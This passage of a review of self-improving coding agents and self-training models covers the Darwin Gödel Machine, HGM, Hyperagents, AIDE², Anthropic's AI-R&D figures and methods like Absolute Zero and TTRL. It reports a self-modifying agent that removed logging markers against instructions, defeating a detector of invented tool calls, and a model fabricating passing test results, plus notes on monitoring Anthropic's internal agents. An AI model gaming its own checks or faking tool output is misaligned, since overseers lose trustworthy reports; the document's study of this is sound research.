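| Polyglot, all tasks | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results support this, especially the 40-point gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Polyglot results give it little support, because the gain is 16.5 points with o3-mini but just over one point with either Claude model. Perhaps the Claude models, unlike o3-mini, could already manage single-file exercises with the simple tools.

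The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never encountered. That is about twice the starting agent's score and close to the 30.7% of the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against the starting agent's 20.0%. That is a difference of nine tasks out of 200, which could be chance. The researchers also ran the DGM on Polyglot's Python exercises alone, and the resulting agent did about as well in the other languages as one that had evolved on all of them.

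The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. It brought the agent roughly level with OpenHands, a human-designed open-source agent that solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model. So the starting agent had been getting much less out of Claude than it could have, and the DGM closed that gap automatically.

How much further such a search could go depends on the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that expanding an agent program helps only as far as its frozen model allows. Later results fit this view. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes one of the DGM's successors, the agent solved 68.3% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified before any self-modification, most likely because its base model was stronger than the DGM's.

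### Removing parts of the system

To find out which parts of the DGM matter, Zhang and colleagues ran versions with one part removed or changed.

| Version | Agent to be edited | Agent that writes the edit | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Any in the archive, by weighted chance | The same agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The best so far | The same agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
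| No self-modification | Any in the archive, by weighted chance | Always the starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The latest working version | The same agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Comparing the full DGM with a version without self-modification provides evidence about recursive self-improvement. That version still searches through an archive of agents, but the starting agent writes every change, so gains in coding ability can't improve later changes. It improved early and then levelled off, 11 points below the full DGM on SWE-bench. In the full DGM, 51.3% of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the version without self-modification. Both results suggest that agents that had become better at coding were also better at modifying themselves.

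The comparison is not quite fair, because the full DGM cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. All had the same number of rounds, but child agents that worked went on to longer tests, and the better agents tended to cost more to run. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls, but it is unclear from their data how the cheaper versions would have done with another $12,000. The SWE-bench figures also appear to come from one run per version. On Polyglot, three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a 10-point gap there is probably not just luck.

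Removing the archive hurt performance the most, and the SWE-bench score rose only three points from where it began. But this version always builds on its latest working program, even if the last change made it worse, and few engineers would work that way. The greedy version, which always builds on the best agent so far, is a better comparison. The full archive beats it by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

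### Did the DGM overfit the benchmark?

The headline SWE-bench score comes from the same 200 tasks that guided the search. These tasks cover only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and about three quarters of the tasks are from Django. Zhang and colleagues give no score for the other 300 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

The effect of selection is visible on Polyglot, where the gain was 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 16.5 points on the whole benchmark. Since the whole benchmark includes those 50 tasks, the gain on unseen exercises was probably even smaller. Most of the improvement is still real. On SWE-bench, a score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could account for only a small part of the 30-point rise. The SWE-bench agent's result on Polyglot is also a proper held-out test.

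The diagnosis step creates another risk, because o1's prompt for a failed SWE-bench task includes the hidden official tests and their results. In principle, o1 could pass on hints that only help pass those tests. Its instructions are to propose general improvements, and Zhang and colleagues found no memorised solutions when they read the logs and code changes. They also cite the transfer results as evidence against such overfitting. The later *Mendel Gödel Machine* experiments withheld the official tests and results during evolution, and the best agent still gained 10 points on the 60-task subset, so a system of this kind does not need them to improve.

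Part of the gain may come from extra attempts. The starting agent submits its first patch, but the best agent can write three and choose between them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should compare such systems with resampling on the same budget, to distinguish a reusable improvement from a longer search for answers to the test tasks. The DGM experiments don't include this comparison. But the version with `str_replace` had already reached 40.5% before the agent began to choose between patches, so at most about a third of the 30-point gain came from that and the other late changes.

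Better results on unseen tasks would still not guarantee correct code. Some wrong patches pass the benchmark's human-written tests, and an agent version that writes more of these will score higher and tend to have more descendants.

### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM on the problem of invented tool results. When its context grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log it listed six Django tests as passed in 0.001 seconds, although nothing had run. Sakana AI, which built the system with the University of British Columbia, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these invented logs then became part of the agent's context, and the agent carried on as if its code had passed.

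To detect invented calls, the researchers had the agent's program add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitates the log tends to copy the markers too, so the detector searched the model's own text for markers, which indicated invented calls. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and received a score from 0 to 2. It earned one point for avoiding invented calls and a second if it also used tools in every call to Claude.

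The run lasted 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved tool-call logging and tried several fixes, such as deleting invented calls from the output.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. One of them replaced the markers with a different log format, despite instructions to leave them alone. The log no longer contained any markers to copy, so the detector found none in the model's text and counted the problem as solved, although the model could still invent tool calls.

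The researchers discovered this by reading the code behind the perfect score, which they could do because the archive records every change and which agent it came from. Nothing in the loop would have stopped agent 114, which had the highest score in the run.

A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch to a structured format. The edit looks like routine tidying, and there is no evidence that the model was trying to defeat the detector. The edit raised the score regardless of the reason for it.

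The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of reward hacking was more common when they left it visible. Hiding the code was not enough here because the detector relied on markers in a part of the program that the agent could edit. An agent that can rewrite its own logging can alter the evidence used to score it, and *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats this as a general threat to the validity of such evaluations.

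Zhang and colleagues connect the episode to Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. One safeguard they suggest exploring is a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest, and that the agent cannot modify. They ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful behaviour. Sakana AI adds that the episode was easy to spot, but that preventing such attempts needs more work.

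### What people still decide

The DGM modifies the coding agent but not the search around it. People wrote the rule for choosing parents, the conditions for entering the archive and the stages of testing. They also wrote the diagnosis prompt, which contains a fair amount of engineering advice, such as to make tools that work on any project and to avoid loops in the agent's code that might never end. The diagnosis comes from o1, a model outside the agent.

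Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They kept the search procedure fixed because evolving it too could require far more computing, and they see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing its own failures. *Hyperagents* (2026), a later paper on systems that can also change their diagnosis step, notes that the DGM's version suits only coding benchmarks. The DGM's scoring rule is also fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) warns that a fixed rule can stop distinguishing between agents once they all score highly, and leaves the system open to reward hacking. The marker episode shows that letting an agent alter its own measurements can be just as bad.

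No independent team appears to have repeated the original experiment, although the code is public. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) adopts the DGM's staged testing but evolves its agents by a different method. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later systems with scores of up to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, but those systems use different base models. These results support the general approach but do not confirm the DGM's rise from 20% to 50% or its ablation results.

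### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), which appeared a month before the DGM, describes a similar system called SICA. It also keeps the base models fixed and edits its own Python code. In each round, the best agent so far looks through the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and makes it. SICA therefore has no separate model for diagnosis, and it always builds on the current best agent.

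The best agent is the one with the highest score, where accuracy counts for half and low cost and speed count for a quarter each. An agent that reaches the five-minute time limit on a task loses half its score for that task.

SICA's accuracy on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. Like the DGM, SICA replaced whole-file overwriting with more precise editing tools, and it also built a tool for finding where a piece of code is defined. The rise was uneven, with accuracy at 47% after round 9, 27% after round 13 and 53% after round 14. The final figure probably overstates the gain somewhat, because it is the highest of 16 scores on the same tasks, and with only 50 tasks a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

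Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute time limit may have lowered the starting score, and that much of the early improvement came from faster, cheaper editing. Some of the gain may therefore come from tasks the first agent could have solved with more time.

SICA made little progress on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Its reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the two sets by itself, while the whole agent averaged 76% across both. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning steps interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

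They also found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones. An agent that began with a poor idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, tended to make worse proposals later. The DGM can get around this by returning to an older branch in its archive. In the ablation table, the greedy version, which follows SICA's rule of always building on the best agent, finished about 10 points behind the full DGM on SWE-bench. This is better evidence for the archive than a comparison of SICA's and the DGM's final scores, because the two systems had different tasks, time limits and starting agents.

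## Agents that rewrite the procedure they improve by

The DGM uses a fixed procedure to improve its coding agent. Later researchers have tried to improve the procedure too. Researchers gave the Huxley-Gödel Machine a better rule for picking parent agents. *Hyperagents* can edit the part of their own program that makes the edits.

The L3 standard of evidence requires comparing the old and new improvers when both start from the same learner and have the same resources, so a rising score alone does not meet it.

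### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, keep the DGM's growing archive but change how the search picks the next agent to modify. Their system, HGM, rates an agent by its *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The measure is *clade-metaproductivity* (CMP), the expected score of the best agent in the clade when the search ends:

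$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big].$$

Here $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search, and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves.

An agent's own score can overstate or understate how well later edits will improve it. An edit that adds special handling for common failures might raise the score immediately but make the code harder to build on. A better way of recording failures might not help the agent solve more tasks now but could lead to better edits later.

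Nobody knows the true CMP until the search is over, so HGM estimates it from the tests run so far. It adds up the passes of everyone in the clade and divides by the total number of tests:

| | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 40 | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Agent B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 27 of 40 | 36 of 60 (60%) |

A search based on each agent's own score would select A, while HGM selects B. HGM's estimate of CMP is an average, but CMP is defined by the best agent in the clade. HGM narrows this gap by testing high-scoring agents more, which gives them more weight in the average.

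The DGM immediately tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks. At each step, HGM instead either creates a new agent or runs an existing one on a single task. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests this allows about 55 agents, with an average of 15 tests each. To choose which agent to modify, HGM draws a random number for each agent from a range based on its clade's passes and failures, then picks the agent with the highest number. Clades with few tests have wide ranges, so their agents are still sometimes chosen. As the budget runs out, the ranges narrow and the search concentrates on the best clades.

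Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the true CMP could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions about which changes to accept. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. HGM has only an estimate of CMP, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will make the same decisions.

### What HGM gained, and at what cost

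To check the estimate, Wang and colleagues compared each method's rating of an agent with the best score its descendants reached. They left the best descendant's branch out of HGM's estimate because it contains the score being predicted. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.78 for HGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM, with each rating weighted by the number of tests behind it. Without the weights, HGM's correlation falls to 0.51, while SICA's stays at 0.44. Some of the correlation may also come from the search itself, because HGM makes more descendants from the clades it rates highly, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

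The team then gave all three methods the same starting agent and a limit of 800 tests. GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini solved the SWE-bench tasks, while two Qwen models did the same jobs on Polyglot.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
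| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck. Its saving in computing time is much larger and probably comes mainly from scheduling, because both methods ran the same number of tests and HGM starts a new job as soon as a processor is free.

A larger run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, and the agent's score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The same tasks guided the search, so the better evidence comes from SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of 300 tasks. On the 207 that are not in SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent solved 34.8% and the final one 40.1%, a gain of 11 tasks. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent program, solved 39.6% with the same model. Wang and colleagues use "human-level" to mean that their search produced an agent program about as good as one designed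 by people.

These results don't show that HGM's later agents are better at improving themselves. A clade may do well because its founder writes good edits, or because the founder's code was a good base for anyone's edits. CMP includes both effects, so separating them requires testing the improver from a new starting point.

### Making the improver editable

Getting better at coding helps an agent edit its own program, but getting better at judging research papers does not. *Hyperagents*, by researchers at Meta and several universities, describes a system for tasks like judging papers. The agent program consists of a *task agent*, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which edits the program. Both are in the same code, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself, which changes how the next version of the agent makes edits.

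DGM-H adds this to the DGM. Its initial task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the answer. Its initial meta agent gets a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code, and can look at earlier agents and their results. It has no equivalent of the DGM's hand-written diagnosis prompt.

The coding experiment used Polyglot, with the same models and number of rounds (80) as the DGM. The median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the tasks that guided the search and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the wider benchmark. Both final scores are four points below the DGM's, so an editable improver brought no clear advantage in coding. However, the system did about as well without a diagnosis prompt written for the purpose.

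The other main experiment combined two tasks in each run. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a *reward function*, code that scores the movements of a simulated four-legged Go2 robot during training. A learning algorithm trains a policy to raise that score. During the search, the agents wrote rewards for walking forward at a target speed. For the final test, they had to write one for getting the robot's torso as high as possible.

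The obvious reward function for the test rewards height. A robot trained on it stands as tall as it can and stays still, which scores 0.348. Jumping scores higher, but the robot has to crouch first, so a good reward function must encourage it to lower its torso temporarily.

The table gives median results on the test tasks over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
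|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 71% (59–75) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H with the meta agent fixed | 0% (0–13) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0% (0–56) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0% (0–51) | 0 (0–0.090) |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 59% (57–65) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Human-designed solution | 63% | 0.348 |

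DGM-H's agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump. The hand-adapted DGM often got no further than rewards that made it stand tall, and its median score equaled that of the obvious reward. However, the difference between DGM-H and the hand-adapted DGM is not statistically significant on either task. DGM-H seems to have done about as well as the DGM did after a person rewrote its instructions.

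The starting agent scored 0% on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so that score doesn't measure how well the model could judge papers. The agents' stored notes imply that about half of the training papers were accepted, so guessing in the right format would score about 50%. Much of the rise to 71% therefore came from fixing the format. The version with a fixed meta agent had a median score of 0%, which means that most of its runs failed to make even this basic fix in 100 rounds. The robot result is less affected by this problem, but it rests on one training task and one test task, both in simulation.

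### Moving a learned improver to a new task

The most direct evidence in *Hyperagents* comes from a task that the system had not met: grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems on a four-point scale. From each of the five earlier runs, the researchers picked one agent to transfer. Like HGM, they judged it by its descendants, using

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j \in D(i)} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,d(i,j)},$$

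where $D(i)$ is the set of agent $i$'s descendants, $\alpha$ is an agent's score and $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between $i$ and $j$. Suppose an agent scores 0.40 and has a child at 0.50, a grandchild at 0.60 and another child at 0.40. Their contributions are 0.06, 0.072 and 0, so $G$ is 0.044. The factor of 0.6 gives less credit for gains that arrive many generations later, since they say less about the original agent.

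The researchers then carried over the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither from each transferred agent, and used the starting version of any part they left behind. The meta agent made 50 rounds of edits to the task agent but could not change itself. The table shows how much the test score rose, in percentage points.

| Part transferred | Gain in each of five runs | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
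| Neither | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Meta agent only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

The comparison between "meta agent only" and "neither" comes close to the L3 standard. Both conditions start with the same task agent, run for the same number of rounds and use separate test problems. The worst run with a transferred meta agent beat the best run without one by 42 points. The conditions are less closely matched in resources, because a meta agent that reads and writes notes may use more computing in each round.

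The transferred meta agents had acquired ways to track their own progress. One had written code to record every version's score and compare recent averages with older ones. Another feature was a memory of past results and plans. In one entry, the system recorded that its latest version had accepted 94% of the papers and fallen to 52% accuracy, attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous version, and proposed stricter criteria for rejection. These methods do not depend on the subject, which may be why they helped with mathematics.

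But the original meta agent is a weak baseline. It has one sentence of instructions, and the initial score on mathematics grading was again 0% because of a formatting fault. DGM-H turned a very poor improver into a competent one, but the experiment doesn't show that the result is better than a competent improver written by a person, because the comparison didn't include one for mathematics grading. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing when the researchers moved them to this task, but their improvement instructions came from other tasks.

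The advantage also faded in longer runs. When the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred agents reached 64% and the ones that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If each gain made the next one faster, we would expect the gap to widen.

In another run, the researchers gave a transferred meta agent an existing human-designed grader to improve. On the full set of problems, the grader's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, while its average error hardly changed (0.178 to 0.175). The researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

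A run of 100 rounds on paper review and robot rewards used about 84 million tokens. Testing the edits used more tokens than making them, which took about 33 million.

### Weco's AIDE²

Weco sells a research agent called AIDE that improves machine-learning programs by writing variants, testing them and building on the best. In July 2026 the company announced AIDE², in which an outer loop rewrites AIDE itself. According to AI Engineer, the outer loop selects improvements under fixed evaluation budgets, so a new version should not be selected just because it ran more tests.

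Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) describes an eight-day run without human intervention. The resulting agent beat a version of the agent program that experts had tuned by hand for two years. Weco, describing its own product, called this the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. A week after the announcement, AI Agent Store (2026) noted that the code and materials needed to reproduce the result had not yet been released.

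The comparison of eight days with two years is also hard to interpret because it measures only calendar time. An automated search can run many experiments in parallel, and its cost depends on how much computing it uses. A fair comparison would match the budgets and test both agents on problems that neither the experts nor the outer loop had used.

AIDE's job is to improve machine-learning code, so a better AIDE is already better at improving other programs. The process is recursive in the stronger sense only if the improved agent takes over the outer loop, which rewrites AIDE, and does that job better than the original from the same starting point.

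### Anthropic's figures on its own research

The agents above change the code around a fixed model. AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published the most detailed figures on this. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Fortune (2026) adds that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

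More code does not mean proportionally faster research. In its August 2026 Risk Report, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The two findings are compatible. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by a factor of

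$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If writing code took 40% of the time on a project and became eight times faster, the whole project would be only about 1.5 times faster, because the other 60% would take as long as before. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic for this reason. Line counts can also overstate progress, since some of the extra code may be of little use.

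In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no person in the loop. At AL3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area was at AL5.

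These figures measure how much work is delegated, not whether the resulting research is better. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic derived them from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may end up evaluating work that AI produced, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An outside rater could reach different figures for both the 26% and the rise from under 1%. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data comparable to that of its own staff, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

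### What people still decide

Hyperagents can edit their prompts, tools, memory and the method they use to make changes. The researchers fixed the tasks, the evaluator, the base model, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which earlier agents to build on. They did this partly so that the system could not tamper with its own scoring. The agents had no access to the test problems, but they could still learn to exploit the training score.

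Two of the tasks also depend on human labels. The correct answers are real conference decisions in paper review and human experts' marks in mathematics grading. Each task used 100 of these judgements for training and another 100 to select the best agents. The coding and robot experiments relied on test suites and a simulator instead. In the transfer result, the improver therefore had very little human guidance on how to improve, but it still relied on many human judgements of what counts as a good answer.

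At Anthropic, people still choose most of the goals. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* calls the remaining gap "research taste", the judgement of which problems are worth solving. Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment quickly but is much worse at deciding which experiment to run. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that developers must also check Claude's code line by line because too often the code does not work.

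About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, too many for people to check everything they did. An automatic monitor screens their actions, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to a person. Mint describes a further step, AL5, in which the AI would find the problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it with nobody involved.

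## Models that train on tasks and answers they produce themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors change the code around a base model, not its weights. To change the weights, developers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a problem several times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score normally depends on a correct answer that a person supplied. Researchers have tried replacing that answer in two ways: running a program and checking the model's answer against its output, or having the model answer the same question many times and treating its most common answer as correct (a pseudo-label).

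### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model on exercises that it wrote itself about short Python programs. An exercise consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. A round goes like this:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier exercises and writes a new program with an input. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list, and the input is [3, 4, 7, 10].
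2. Python runs the program and gets 14. The system throws out programs that crash, use unsafe packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The same model attempts the exercise several times. It may have to predict the output, or find an input that produces 14. In another kind of exercise, it has to write the program from a description and some examples.
4. Python checks each attempt. Any input that produces 14 is correct, so [14] is as good as the original list. A program that the model writes also has to work on examples it has not seen.
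5. Training rewards the model for correct solutions and for writing exercises of a useful difficulty.

The reward for writing an exercise is 1 minus the model's success rate at solving it, or zero if the model always or never succeeds. An exercise the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. The process started from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged.

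The table shows average benchmark scores before and after training.

| Base model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The 7B Qwen model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Llama did slightly better when trained on human-selected mathematics problems. On tasks similar to the exercises, the 3B model levelled off, while the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 training steps.

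Mathematics scores rose most, although the exercises were all about code. Some of that rise may reflect ability the models already had. The 14B model began with a lower mathematics score than the 7B model, which suggests its initial score understated its ability.

Python can reliably check the answers here because the exercises are only about what a program does. Running a program can't show whether it does what its user wanted.

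### Planting bugs and repairing them

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to real software. The model starts with a working copy of a project and has to find out for itself which tests exist and how to run them. It then breaks the project and learns to repair it.

To plant a bug, the model removes or changes code so that some tests fail, then weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug. The same model then tries to repair the broken project, using the changes that would restore the tests as its task description. The reward for a repair is +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

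Automatic checks reject badly made bugs. The bug must break tests that passed before, and weakening the tests must hide some of those failures. Restoring any one of the changed files must fix at least one failing test, which keeps the model from padding a bug with irrelevant changes. The system erases the project's version history so the model can't look up the original code, and it restores the original test files before scoring a repair. The code left by a failed repair can become a new bug, which is closer to the mistakes that developers make.

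The researchers used Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta. After self-training, its score rose 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a second copy trained on human-written issues and tests. Both benchmarks contain faulty tests, but the two copies were scored on the same ones. The self-trained copy had never been trained on a written bug report, so its gain carried over to a different kind of task.

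How the model planted bugs had some effect on how much it learned. When the prompt just asked for a bug, the model tended to change a single line, and it learned little from repairing such bugs. It learned more from bugs made by removing large pieces of code or undoing past changes to the project. Continuing to plant new bugs worked better than repairing a fixed collection of old ones. As in *Absolute Zero*, bugs of the right difficulty earned a higher reward, but removing this part of the reward made little difference. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate is too noisy and gives too little information about why a bug was hard.

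Nobody judged individual repairs, but people had written the projects and their tests. If those tests are weak, training also rewards incorrect patches that pass them.

Later systems try to choose better practice tasks. *SWE-growth* (2026) selects tasks on which a teacher model does better than the student, because a valid bug may still teach the student nothing. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions they write themselves, with a search engine as the outside source of information.

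### Test-time reinforcement learning

For many questions, there is no program to run that can check the answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's most common answer instead. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training then uses 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for the rest. The model's answers change as it trains, so later pseudo-labels can be better than the first ones.

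With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The model trained on the test questions, though without their answers, so these are not held-out results. But training on one benchmark also improved its scores on the others, and on MATH-500 it did nearly as well as a copy trained with the correct answers.

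Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller version of the model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones, so it was probably failing the easiest ones for some reason other than difficulty. Its answers to them averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. It seems to have learned to finish its answers, since after training they averaged 624 tokens and its score on those problems was 71.2%.

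The method worked on AIME even though only 37% of the first pseudo-labels were right. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits", in which a wrong label still gives an answer the right score. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and in ten attempts the model gives 15 twice, 12 once and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 15, so those seven answers score 0, as they would have with the correct label. On AIME, 92% of the scores initially matched those the correct label would have given.

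That figure makes the signal look better than it is. In the example, seven of the ten scores are right, but training reinforces only the two wrong 15s, and the one correct answer scores 0. The model can still improve if the vote is right on enough other questions and what it learns from them carries over.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. The remaining 10% is spread over other answers. After $N$ votes, the wrong answer leads by $0.1N$ votes on average, while the random variation in that lead grows only as about $0.94\sqrt{N}$. More votes therefore make the wrong pseudo-label more certain:

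| Votes | Chance that the wrong answer becomes the pseudo-label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 64 | 80% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

Training then reinforces it. Say that each round multiplies the probability of the rewarded answer by 1.5 and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the wrong answer wins every vote, the model changes like this:

| Rounds of training | Right answer | Popular wrong answer | Other answers |
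|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 60% | 8% |
| 2 | 25% | 69% | 6% |
| 3 | 18% | 77% | 5% |

After one round, a majority vote over 64 answers would pick the wrong answer about 99% of the time. If the right answer had started at 50% and the wrong one at 40%, the same process would have improved the model. The right answer only has to be the most common one for the vote to pick it, even if it falls short of an outright majority.

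*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote each round, and uses a tool to check the answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. A stricter threshold excludes many doubtful labels, but not errors that the model makes almost every time.

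*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that majority voting discards everything except the winning answer. A 50–40 split and a 90–5 split produce the same pseudo-label, although the first deserves much less trust. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) notes that other researchers have documented collapse, but that the field still lacks a formal account of when these labels are reliable.

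### R-Zero

Test-time reinforcement learning still needs someone to supply the questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement by alternately training two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them.

For each question, the Solver gives ten answers. If a share $\hat{p}$ of them agrees with the most common answer, the Challenger earns

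$$1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these, with its majority answers as pseudo-labels.

The reason for aiming at 50% is that a model learns most from problems it solves about half the time. The argument uses a lower bound on the distance between the Solver and the best possible one,

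$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2},$$

where $p$ is the probability of success and $\beta$ is a training setting. The bound is largest at $p = 0.5$. But $\hat{p}$ measures agreement with the majority, not success. The question in the example above, with a popular wrong answer at 50%, would on average come close to earning the Challenger its maximum reward. R-Zero therefore seeks out questions on which its pseudo-labels are least certain.

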